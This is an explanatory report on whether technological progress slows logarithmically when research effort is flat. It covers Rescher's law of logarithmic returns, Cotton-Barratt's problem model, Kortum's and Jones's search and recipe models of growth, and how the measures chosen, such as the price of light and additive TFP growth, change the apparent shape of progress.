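# Diminishing returns in technology: whether progress is logarithmic when the pressure to innovate is low

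## What logarithmic progress and innovation pressure mean

Diminishing returns in technology is the tendency of each further improvement to take more effort than the one before it. Economists have looked for it in computer chips, crop yields and new medicines, and philosophers of science in the output of whole disciplines. In a stronger version of the idea, each equal step forward takes a fixed multiple of the effort that the last step took. If that is right, a technology keeps improving for as long as people work on it, but its progress follows a logarithmic curve, getting slower and slower, unless they keep increasing their effort. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same arithmetic when they describe steady progress that companies achieve with exponentially growing resources.

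People often confuse two meanings of logarithmic progress. Progress is logarithmic in effort if each doubling of total effort brings the same further gain. It is logarithmic in time if each equal gain takes the same multiple of the years the last one took. The first implies the second only when people put in the same effort every year.

### From effort to time

Effort here means the resources that go into improving a technology, whether researchers, money or computation. One can count it per year or as a running total, and the difference matters below. The rule that each doubling of the running total brings the same further gain is the law of logarithmic returns, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed for science in 1978 and which Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, later reached independently. In symbols:

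P = a log₂(R)

P is progress, R is cumulative effort, and a is the gain from each doubling. (The base of the logarithm is a convenience. Another base only changes the value of a.)

Suppose a equals 1 and a field receives one unit of effort a year. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, its progress is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first gain takes one year and each later gain takes twice as long as the one before, so the tenth takes 512 years and arrives in year 1,024. The initial zero only marks where the count begins, and the technology may already have some value by then. The formula is undefined at R = 0, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as R approaches zero, and Cotton-Barratt claims the law only "over a reasonable range". He expects returns to be better than logarithmic when a field is new and worse when it is nearly exhausted.

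If the returns stay the same but effort grows so that the cumulative total doubles every two years from one unit in year 0, the first gain arrives in year 2, the second in year 4, and the tenth in year 20 instead of year 1,024. The technology has not become easier to improve. By year 20 the field has used 1,024 units of effort, about 300 of them in the twentieth year alone, compared with 0.4 of a unit in the first year.

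If cumulative effort R doubles every d years, then R = R₀ × 2^(t/d), where R₀ is the total at the start and t is the time in years. Substituting this into the formula gives P = a log₂(R₀) + (a/d)t. Exponentially growing effort with logarithmic returns therefore produces linear progress, a result that Cotton-Barratt calls the "linear outputs" corollary. With flat effort, the yearly gain shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

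In this report, linear growth adds a fixed amount per period, and exponential growth adds a fixed percentage. A review of Rescher's later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the same definitions and states the law as a rule that adding to knowledge requires multiplying information. The review also says that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, but this is true at only one point on a logarithmic curve. In general, doubling P requires squaring R. For example, a field that has made three gains with 8 units of effort needs 64 units in total to reach six gains and 4,096 to reach twelve.

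Cotton-Barratt illustrates how to estimate the constant a for a real field. Suppose that investment in medical research has grown by 3% a year and that the research has added about six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then corresponds to 0.6 months of healthy life, or about 14 months per doubling, with a doubling about every 23 years. If funders froze the annual budget, the total spent so far would equal about 34 years of that budget, so the next 14 months of healthy life would take 34 years to arrive, and the 14 months after that would take 68. Research would still be adding healthy life at the old rate on the day of the freeze and would take 34 years to slow to half that rate, so a decade of data after a change in funding might show very little.

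### Return curves and effort paths

Logarithmic returns are one possibility among several. Under a power law, progress is proportional to cumulative effort raised to some exponent k, and returns diminish when k is between 0 and 1. Under linear returns, the thousandth unit of effort produces as much progress as the first. The table combines each of these return curves with two effort paths and describes the long run, after cumulative effort has grown well past its starting value.

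| Return curve | Flat effort per year | Exponentially growing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: P = a log₂(R) | Logarithmic in time; each equal gain takes twice as long as the last | Linear in time; equal gains at equal intervals |
| Power law: P proportional to R^k, with k between 0 and 1 | Power law in time; progress slows, but less sharply | Exponential in time, at k times the growth rate of effort |
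| Linear: P proportional to R | Linear in time | Exponential in time, at the growth rate of effort |

If cumulative effort rises from 1 unit to 1,024, linear returns multiply progress by 1,024, a power law with k = ½ (a square root) multiplies it by 32, and logarithmic returns with a = 1 add 10 to it. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) found that the square root fit the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics better than the logarithm did.

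More than one cell of the table leads to the same path over time. A straight line can come from logarithmic returns with exponentially growing effort, or from linear returns with flat effort. An exponential can come from a power law or from linear returns. A chart of a technology's progress over time is therefore not enough to infer its return curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) describe a real example in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Under Moore's law, in the form they use, cost falls exponentially with time, while under Wright's law it falls as a power of cumulative production. The two laws become indistinguishable when production grows exponentially, a point they credit to Sahal, and in their data the two performed almost equally well.

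The same history can fit either of the first two rows of the table, depending on how the analyst measures progress, P. If the number of transistors on a chip follows a power law in effort, the number of times that count has doubled grows logarithmically with effort.

### Innovation pressure

In this report, "innovation pressure" means the incentives that determine how much effort goes into improving a technology, such as buyer demand, competition, war, regulation and funding. It is not a standard term in economics or the history of technology. Pressure is low when effort is flat or falling, and high when effort is growing.

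Unlike in ordinary speech, pressure here depends on whether research effort is growing, not on how large it is. A large industry that has spent the same research budget every year for thirty years is under low pressure, while a handful of laboratories that double their staff every two years are under high pressure. This follows from the arithmetic above. With logarithmic returns, a field with twice the budget is further along the curve, but its progress still slows if that budget stays flat.

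Pressure in this sense affects progress only through effort. Incentives determine how much effort people put in over time, and the return curve describes how much progress that effort produces. A government may badly want a better battery, but that won't speed up progress if it can't hire more chemists. Effort is also far easier to measure than incentives, so any test of the claim has to start from effort and treat incentives as the explanation for it.

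Cotton-Barratt points out that the economy grows roughly exponentially, so a field that keeps a fixed share of it already meets the condition for linear progress, which is exponential growth in effort. A field whose share is rising can grow much faster for some decades, but no share can rise exponentially forever. Suppose a field's effort, both annual and cumulative, has grown by 30% a year and then settles down to growth of 3%. With logarithmic returns, it goes from one gain every 2.6 years to, eventually, one every 23 years. Progress is still linear but about one-ninth as fast, and people used to the old pace may think the technology has stopped improving.

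### Diminishing returns, plateaus and ceilings

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Progress can still continue without end, and on a logarithmic curve it does, because enough effort will eventually take it past any given level. A plateau is a level at which progress has stopped or nearly stopped, for whatever reason. A ceiling is a limit in the technology itself that no amount of effort can pass. For instance, no lamp can turn more than 100% of its electricity into light. Continued work on a technology with a ceiling eventually leads to a plateau, but a plateau can also form far below any ceiling because people stopped working on the technology.

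The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives a clean example of a plateau without a ceiling. In his model new ideas come from people, so population stands in for research effort. The percentage growth of knowledge in a year rises with the number of people and falls as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, N is the population, α is a constant, and λ governs how much extra people add. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the population is constant, living standards rise without bound, but more and more slowly. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, knowledge and income per person both level off. Jones assumes that productivity initially grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, and takes values of β between 2 and 3 from case studies of research. Income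 per person then levels off at 60 to 90% above today's level.

Knowledge levels off because research effort dwindles, though the equation itself sets no limit on knowledge. When the population falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years of research at today's level. In the version of the model with λ = 1, a constant population would do that much research in a century, reach the same income and then exceed it.

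Jones also runs the model with β = 0, so that ideas do not get harder to find. A constant population then produces exponential growth forever, but a shrinking one still ends on a plateau, with income 170% higher than today. So a plateau is not good evidence of diminishing returns, let alone of a ceiling, unless we know what happened to research effort.

The same reasoning applies to the logarithmic law. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 units of effort, adds one unit this year, and adds 1% less each year after that. Its future effort sums to 100 units, which doubles the total once and so brings only one more gain. If effort had stayed flat at one unit a year, that gain would have taken a century, and another would have followed 200 years later. When innovation pressure is low, progress can therefore keep slowing without ever stopping, if effort stays flat, or level off, if effort falls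 fast enough for the sum of all future effort to be finite.

### What the claim predicts

If effort stays constant, the claim predicts that progress will slow. Rescher reached this conclusion for science as a whole, according to *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), a critical notice in the journal *Dialogue*. He held that science had progressed at a constant pace while the scientific enterprise grew exponentially, and that in a world of zero growth knowledge would grow ever more slowly, which he called "logarithmic retardation". The notice adds that science would approach a state of zero growth asymptotically. On a logarithmic curve, the rate of growth tends to zero but the total has no upper limit, so this is not a forecast that knowledge will approach a final level.

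The claim predicts steady progress where effort grows exponentially. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog essay on data gathered by economists, reports that most measurable fields show constant progress while the number of researchers rises exponentially. Progress here means percentage growth, so a unit of P might be a doubling of crop yield rather than a fixed number of tonnes. The pattern is consistent with logarithmic returns in that unit. A field that kept up a steady pace for a long time on flat effort would count against the claim, since that points to linear returns. So would a field that slowed while its effort grew at an undiminished exponential rate, since its returns would have to be worse than logarithmic, perhaps because a ceiling was near.

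The claim predicts that a jump in effort will speed up progress only for a time. If a war or a new market permanently raises effort in the earlier example from one unit a year to four in year 16, the fifth gain arrives in year 20 instead of year 32. The sixth comes in year 28 and the seventh in year 44, so the intervals are 4, 8 and 16 years, doubling as they did before. By year 28, progress is as slow as it was just before the jump. The field stays ahead of where it would have been, but never by more than two gains, because four times the effort is two doublings.

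A temporary burst of effort has a smaller lasting effect. If a crash programme adds 16 units in year 16 and effort then returns to one unit a year, the field immediately advances by one full gain. Its lead over the path without the programme then shrinks as ordinary effort accumulates on both, falling to about a third of a gain by year 64.

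## Why returns to research might be logarithmic

Rescher inferred the law of logarithmic returns from the history of science. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a constant rate while the resources of science had grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, so he concluded that science has them.

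Later writers have tried to derive the law from assumptions about research. Cotton-Barratt treats a field as a collection of problems, some far harder than others, while economists have treated research as a random search for better designs. Both can produce logarithmic returns, but fairly small changes to the assumptions produce a different curve.

### Rescher's evidence and explanations

Rescher's inference depends on which discoveries count as first-rate. His evidence of steady progress was the number of Nobel Prizes and academy memberships and the size of encyclopedias and general textbooks. These are weak measures because institutions fix some of them in advance. No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize, and many academies elect a set number of members each year, so those counts would have stayed fairly flat even if discovery had sped up.

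The inference also relies on two smooth trends, and anything else that changed steadily over the same period could have produced the same pattern. For instance, if science recruited less talented people as it expanded, discoveries per scientist would have fallen even if the problems had not become harder.

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people who worked in a field with the number of first-rate contributors. The early phases followed the square-root law, and the rest of his results fit a logarithm.

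Some of Wagner-Döbler's other results are less favourable to Rescher. The ratio between the growth of (logarithmic) manpower and the growth of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science moves in cycles. When he counted new theorems, formulas and axioms in mathematics instead of people, he found constant or increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good proxy for progress. The test therefore supports the law only for one kind of output in mature fields.

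Rescher explained the law by the limits of scientific instruments. A telescope or a particle accelerator can reveal only so much, and once researchers have found it, they need a more powerful one. If each generation of instruments costs a fixed multiple of the last and reveals about the same number of important things, returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt objects that this explanation covers only some areas of research. Wagner-Döbler's results support his objection, since he found no difference between mathematics and physics even though mathematicians hardly needed instruments in the nineteenth century.

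Rescher also gave a more abstract argument. He counted new information as knowledge only if it enlarged the existing body of information by at least a fixed percentage. If the threshold is 1%, a field with 1,000 papers needs ten papers' worth of new information to gain one unit of knowledge, while a field with 100,000 papers needs 1,000 papers' worth. A field then gains about 463 units as it grows from 1,000 papers to 100,000, and another 463 as it grows from 100,000 to 10 million. Knowledge is logarithmic in information here only because Rescher defined significance relative to the amount of existing information, whereas the value of a cure to patients doesn't depend on how many papers came before it.

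### Problems of very different difficulty

Cotton-Barratt imagines a field as a set of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit (what the solution is worth). He assumes that the difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take between 10 and 100 days of work as take between 100 and 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are on average as valuable as easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

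Suppose there are 20 problems that take about one day each, 20 that take about ten days, 20 that take about a hundred, and so on, and that each group brings roughly the same benefit. Researchers who start with the easiest will have spent 20 days after finishing the first group, 220 after the second and 2,220 after the third. Each equal gain multiplies the total time spent by roughly ten, so returns are logarithmic.

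Researchers might not take the easiest problems first, so Cotton-Barratt considers how their choices would depend on what they know. If they knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. These ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, so the same argument applies, although perhaps over a different range of effort. If they knew only the difficulties, they would start with the easiest problems. If they knew neither, they might work on all the problems at once, with equal effort on each. Real researchers have partial knowledge, and Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between these extremes.

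He tries this out on a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units. The whole field takes 2,610 units. (Cotton-Barratt gives 2,484, which seems to leave out the hardest problem.)

Because the benefits are equal, taking the easiest problem first is also the best possible order. Solving k problems this way takes R = 20 × (1.05^k − 1) units, which we can rearrange to give the number solved:

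k = ln(1 + R/20) / ln(1.05)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Once R is much larger than 20, the 1 hardly matters, and each doubling of effort solves about 14 more problems.

Working in parallel is slower because much of the effort goes into problems that are still far from a solution. The table shows how many problems researchers have solved by each point, and the marginal return (the progress from one more unit of effort) as a percentage of its value after 200 units.

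| Total effort so far | Logarithmic prediction | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% (49 solved) | 100% (16 solved) |
| 1,000 | 20% | 22% (80 solved) | 26% (58 solved) |
| 2,000 | 10% | 11% (94 solved) | 19% (81 solved) |

When researchers solve the easiest problems first, returns stay close to the logarithmic prediction throughout. When they work on problems in parallel, the marginal return falls more slowly. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 predicted by the logarithmic law, because each solved problem frees effort for the rest and the last few get a great deal of it.

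Cotton-Barratt suspects that this is an artefact of the model, because the number of open questions in a field usually grows as people work on it. He mentions the classification of finite simple groups, in algebra, as a possible exception. The discrepancy also depends on how close the field is to running out of problems. When he extends the list to 200 problems with the same 5% steps, the marginal return under parallel work falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units.

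### Where the problem model breaks down

The logarithm describes a very new field poorly. In the example with 100 problems, solved from easiest to hardest, the first 10 units of effort solve 8 problems and the next 10 solve 6 more. Each further doubling of effort solves more problems than the last, until the gain settles near 14. Returns still diminish, but less sharply than under a logarithmic law, which at least roughly matches what Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines. The logarithm also fails late in a field's life, because progress stops once researchers have solved every problem on the list.

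The model also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because progress then comes mostly in a single jump instead of following a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating this as a single problem of unknown difficulty. If researchers can't tell whether it will take one year of work or a thousand, each doubling of effort may have about the same chance of solving it. The expected benefit is then logarithmic in effort, even though the actual benefit is all or nothing.

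The assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated matters more than it may seem. Suppose researchers always take the best remaining opportunity, and the total effort they can spend at a return of at least q per unit is proportional to q^(−s). This is a Pareto distribution, in which very good opportunities are rare but have no upper limit, and a larger s means that opportunities thin out faster as q rises. After R units of effort, the marginal return is proportional to R^(−1/s), and adding up the marginal returns gives total progress:

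- If s = 1, the marginal return is proportional to 1/R, and progress is logarithmic.
- If s = 2, the marginal return is proportional to 1/√R, and progress grows as the square root of effort.
- If s = ½, the marginal return is proportional to 1/R², and progress approaches a ceiling.

Cotton-Barratt's example corresponds to s = 1, because solving every problem up to difficulty d takes effort roughly proportional to d, and the last of them returns 1/d per unit of effort. If harder problems tend to be more valuable, s is greater than 1; a benefit proportional to the square root of difficulty, for example, gives s = 2. If the easy problems are the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says they sometimes are, s is less than 1 and returns are worse than logarithmic. Logarithmic returns are therefore the boundary case between returns that rise as a power of effort and returns that level off.

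### Research as random search

Economists have often used another model, in which researchers try one design after another and keep the best. A company that tests thousands of compounds to find one drug works somewhat like this. In the model, the quality of each new design is a random draw from a distribution, and progress is the highest quality drawn so far.

If researchers have tried n designs, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is approximately ln n + 0.577 when n is large. This logarithmic growth holds for any continuous distribution of quality, but the size of the improvements depends on the distribution. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, applies this result to patents, assuming that an idea earns a patent only if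 it beats every earlier idea for the same product.

The simplest case is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which the chance that a design is better than z is e^(−z). This distribution has no memory. Whatever the current record, a design that beats it does so by 1 on average. The expected quality of the best design is therefore equal to the expected number of records:

expected best of n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

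If a laboratory tries 100 designs a year, its best design has an expected quality of about 5.2 after one year, 7.5 after ten years and 9.8 after a hundred. The last ninety years add roughly as much as the nine before them. The record rises by about 0.7 in the second year and by about 0.01 in the hundredth. Progress slows even though the laboratory and its methods stay the same, because it becomes very hard to beat the best of the earlier designs, which number 9,900 by the start of the hundredth year.

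For other distributions, we can use a theorem that Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* for any continuous distribution. If we multiply the number of draws so far, n, by the chance that the next draw beats the current record, the distribution of the product approaches a fixed distribution with a mean of 1 as n grows. The record therefore tends to be near the level that a single draw has a 1/n chance of exceeding. We can find roughly how the record grows by setting the chance of exceeding z equal to 1/n and solving for z.

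For the exponential distribution, e^(−z) = 1/n gives z = ln n. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of exceeding z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), which gives z ≈ √(2 ln n). For a Pareto distribution, the chance is z^(−b), where b is the tail exponent, so z = n^(1/b). For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the chance is 1 − z, so z = 1 − 1/n and the record approaches a ceiling of 1. The table gives the expected record in each case for a laboratory that tries 100 designs a year.

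| Distribution of quality | Growth of the record with n | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln n | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | √(2 ln n) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, b = 2 | √n | 17.7 | 56 | 177 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/n | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

The rows use the same effort and search method and differ only in the distribution of quality. When quality is exponentially distributed, progress is logarithmic. Under a normal distribution, progress is a little slower, since the first tenfold increase in designs adds about 0.73 to the record and the next adds about 0.61. Under a Pareto distribution with b = 2, the record more than triples with every tenfold increase.

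Jones shows that if the logarithm of quality follows a normal distribution, the record grows as an exponential of √(ln n), which is eventually faster than any power of ln n but slower than any power of n. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has such a thin tail that the record grows only as ln(ln n).

All of these results assume that researchers draw at random from a fixed distribution. In practice, a chemist who finds a promising compound will try similar ones next, and a discovery in physics may make a whole class of better designs possible. Such learning can raise the average quality of new attempts and keep progress from slowing as much as it does in the table.

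### Kortum's model of economic growth

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) used random search to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment increased sixfold.

The constant rate of patenting follows from how often a new idea beats all earlier ones. If each new idea has a 1/n chance of beating all n ideas so far, the expected number of patents in a year is roughly the number of new ideas divided by the running total, which is the total's growth rate. When cumulative research grows by 5% a year, each product therefore gets about 0.05 patents a year, whether the total is a thousand ideas or a million. When the number of new ideas each year is constant, the expected number of patents a year falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since research began.

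To explain constant productivity growth as well, Kortum needed each patent to improve the product by the same percentage on average, however good the product already was. In the 1994 version of the model, he proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Under an exponential distribution, each record adds a fixed amount, so exponentially growing research would produce only linear growth in productivity, and the percentage growth rate would tend to zero.

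With a Pareto distribution, productivity is roughly proportional to n^(1/b), so it grows at 1/b times the growth rate of cumulative research. The tail exponent b plays the same role as the difficulty exponent β in the growth equation. As with the transistor counts mentioned earlier, productivity follows a power law in cumulative research, so the number of times it has doubled grows logarithmically.

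The gain from each doubling of research may be small. Kortum notes that econometric estimates of 1/b are generally below 0.1, and at 0.1 a doubling of cumulative research raises productivity by only about 7%. A sixfold increase over forty years, or about 4.5% a year, would add less than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Although the model can reproduce the trends, industrial research explained only 10 to 20% of US productivity growth when Kortum set the model's parameters to match such estimates.

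Learning from past research could account for part of the gap. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum allows past research to improve the distribution from which researchers draw, but he limits the size of this effect because a strong effect would have prevented the observed fall in patents per researcher.

Kortum's model also explains why people keep funding research as it gets harder. Each new patent takes more work, but in a growing economy it applies to more production and earns more money. When the population grows at a steady rate, these two effects balance, and a constant share of people choose to do research. If the population stops growing, research and productivity growth eventually stop in the 1994 version of the model. Better techniques still exist at that point, because the Pareto distribution has no upper limit, but finding them no longer pays. In this report's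 terms, productivity plateaus because innovation pressure has fallen.

### Combining ideas

Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution to get economic growth. He also thought Kortum's model left out the important fact that new ideas often combine old ones. His example was Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, metallurgical advances and a wine press.

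In Jones's model, ideas are recipes and N is the number of ingredients that researchers have worked through. Each recipe either includes or leaves out each ingredient, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The quality of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses the best one. If quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best recipe has an expected quality of about ln(2^N) + 0.577. That is about 7.5 with 10 ingredients, 14.4 with 20 and 28.3 with 40. Expected quality rises roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients because the number of recipes grows exponentially, which cancels out the logarithm.

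If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity, even though the distribution has a thin tail. With a normal distribution, productivity also grows exponentially, but at half the rate, because the record rises with the square root of the number of ingredients. The Pareto distribution that Kortum needed would now produce explosive growth. A Gompertz distribution, which has a much thinner tail, still gives only linear growth.

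In the simplest version of Jones's model, flat research effort produces linear progress rather than ever slower progress. Each researcher works through a fixed number of new ingredients a year, so a constant number of researchers adds the same number every year. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the best recipe then improves by a constant amount each year, though that amount is a shrinking percentage of the level already reached. Jones also allows for ingredients that get harder to work through as their number grows, in which case progress under flat effort does slow down.

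One objection is that nobody could test so many recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million recipes, and going from 40 to 41 adds about a trillion. If every recipe took the same effort to test, total effort would be proportional to the number of recipes, and returns would be logarithmic again. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at a glance. The economist George Akerlof remarked that most are like "chicken ice cream", and chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny share of the possibilities. Jones adds that research teams have grown, perhaps because good combinations have become harder to evaluate.

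This reply is more convincing in some fields than in others. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without making it, but a chemist may have to test a molecule to find out whether it is safe. The shape of the curve therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can rule out bad ideas in advance.

Patent data offer a way to compare the two models. In Kortum's model, improvements are large on average, so a constant number of patents per year is enough for steady growth. With thin tails, each improvement is small relative to the current level, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing number of them. Kortum could point out that American inventors received about 40,000 US patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, according to Jones, the number had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones argues that in Kortum's model this increase would imply an eightfold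 rise in the rate of economic growth, which clearly hasn't happened.

Changes in patent law may explain some of this increase, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which other economists had identified from the text of patents as new and influential. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then grew about eightfold by 2002. Jones concludes that the evidence favours his model. The long-run increase does count against a constant flow of important ideas, but the stable period and later surge don't fit the steady exponential growth that his model predicts, especially since income per person grew at a stable rate throughout.

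### When the logarithm holds

Each model requires different conditions for returns to be logarithmic. Rescher's explanation requires each generation of instruments to cost a fixed multiple of the last and to reveal a similar number of discoveries. Cotton-Barratt's requires difficulties that are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, benefits unrelated to difficulty, and a field that is neither very new nor nearly exhausted. Random search requires a stable distribution with an exponential tail and attempts that all take about the same resources. If the tail is Pareto instead, returns are logarithmic only when we measure progress in percentages or doublings. Jones's combinatorial model gives logarithmic returns only if researchers have to spend resources testing each recipe separately.

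These conditions are difficult to check while a technology is still improving. A laboratory that has tried 1,000 designs has almost no information about the one-in-a-million design that would beat them all. A distribution that looks exponential so far may have a thicker or thinner tail, or a hard limit, just beyond the current record.

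## How the choice of measure changes the shape of progress

A count that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, such as the number of transistors on a chip, grows exponentially. The number of times it has doubled goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line. Similarly, if a series rises by a fixed amount each year, its logarithm grows logarithmically. An analyst can give any steadily rising series almost any rising shape by choosing a suitable scale. Calling progress "logarithmic" therefore means something only if there is a good reason to measure it in a particular unit. The best reason is that equal steps in that unit make an equal difference to what people value or can do.

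People may reasonably disagree about which unit to use. Suppose engineers improve a car from 10 miles per gallon to 20, and then to 40. In miles per gallon, the second improvement is twice as large as the first. But a commuter who drives 10,000 miles a year would use 1,000 gallons, then 500, then 250, so the second improvement saves her half as much fuel as the first. An explorer who has one tank of fuel and can't refill it would prefer to measure progress in miles per gallon, because she cares about how far she can travel.

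Economists usually measure growth in percentages. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, a Roots of Progress essay on economic stagnation, defends this because an economy invests part of its output in further growth. If it invests 10% of its resources each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested, it grows by 3% a year whatever its size. This argument is weaker for a single technology. Faster computers help engineers design the next generation of chips, but a better lamp does little to help anyone invent another lamp.

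Even for computers, the rate of progress depends on the measure. Kling, in *Computers and Productivity*, quotes the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that computing power grew by 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. But Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, argued that increasingly complex software used up much of the extra speed and memory, and that later refinements helped the average user much less than the first spreadsheets and word processors had. Progress could therefore be exponential in calculations per second and much slower in useful office work.

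### The price of light

Official statistics can miss most of the progress in a technology because they follow the prices of products, and the products keep changing. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, showed how large this error can be by calculating the price of light itself, per lumen-hour. A lumen is a unit of visible light, and a candle gives off about 13. Nordhaus experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters to compare ancient and modern technology (BBC, *Why the falling cost of light matters*).

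A conventional price index adds up changes in the prices of the things people buy to make light. By that method, the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). By Nordhaus's method, the price fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. He concluded that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of 3.6 to 3.9% a year over 192 years.

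The error arises mostly when one product replaces another. If a candle gives 13 lumens for a penny an hour and a new lamp gives 1,300 lumens for two pence an hour, the price per lumen-hour has fallen by 98%. A statistician who counts one lamp as equivalent to one candle will record that the price has doubled, and one who starts tracking lamp prices only after everyone has switched will record no change.

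If an index made the same percentage error every year, an exponential curve would remain exponential and only its steepness would change. But the errors tend to be largest when a product is new, which changes the curve's shape. Bresnahan and Gordon report that the price of American cars, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by about 5% a year from 1906 to 1940, and faster than that in the first decade. By 1935, when the US consumer price index first included cars, this price had halved at least twice, so the index missed the period of fastest progress.

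CT scanners are a more extreme case. *Product Innovations, Price Indices, and the Mismeasurement of Economic Performance* estimated their value to buyers and found that their real price fell by an average of 55% a year over the technology's first decade. An unadjusted index rose substantially. Even a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for each measurable feature, captured only a small fraction of the decline.

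Measures like Nordhaus's can also exaggerate progress. He speculated about how far similar errors had distorted the history of wages. Official data showed that real wages in the United States rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, while his estimates ranged from 40-fold to 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten worked backwards from average disposable income in 1991, which was about $17,200. The official figure implies an income of $1,300 in 1800, in 1991 dollars, but Nordhaus's estimates imply $430 or only $90. It is hard to believe that the average American lived on $90 a year, or about 25 cents a day. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that diminishing returns to lumens, computer speed and horsepower may be part of the explanation.

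The British history of light shows why the value of a lumen might fall. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much of it. The first extra lumens let people read and work after dark. Much later, extra lumens lit rooms that were already bright enough. Progress was roughly exponential if we measure it by the amount of light a pound can buy, but the number of hours a day in which a household can see well enough to read cannot exceed 24.

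### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

The choice between amounts and percentages also affects how economists see the progress of whole countries. They usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. A common version of the calculation is:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much output an economy produces from a given amount of capital and hours of work. Growth theory normally assumes that TFP rises by a constant percentage each year, but the working paper *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) claims that it rises by a constant amount.

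In his simplest test, he fitted an exponential and a straight line to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, then used each to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. Both fit the early period equally well, but the exponential overshot badly afterwards, while the straight line stayed close to the data. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but about half that after forty years, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the slowdown in American productivity growth is what we should expect when steady absolute gains are measured as percentages.

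Philippon then repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, re-estimating the trend every year and forecasting ten years ahead. The straight-line model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60% larger on average. He also found that American growth became much steadier after the Second World War when he measured it in percentages, but its ups and downs barely changed in absolute size.

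*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) later tested the idea more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) It initially assigned the exponential model a 90% probability, then updated that figure according to how well each model predicted American TFP. By 2022, when the data end, nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model. However, the method compares only these two models, and the paper acknowledges that it could not reject a curve that bends upwards less sharply than an exponential. The results for China were ambiguous.

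If TFP growth is additive, output per hour, and with it living standards, would still rise by increasing amounts because higher productivity encourages investment. Its percentage growth would nevertheless tend towards zero. In Philippon's exponential forecast, the American economy doubles between 2020 and 2060 with population held constant, compared with growth of 59% in the additive forecast.

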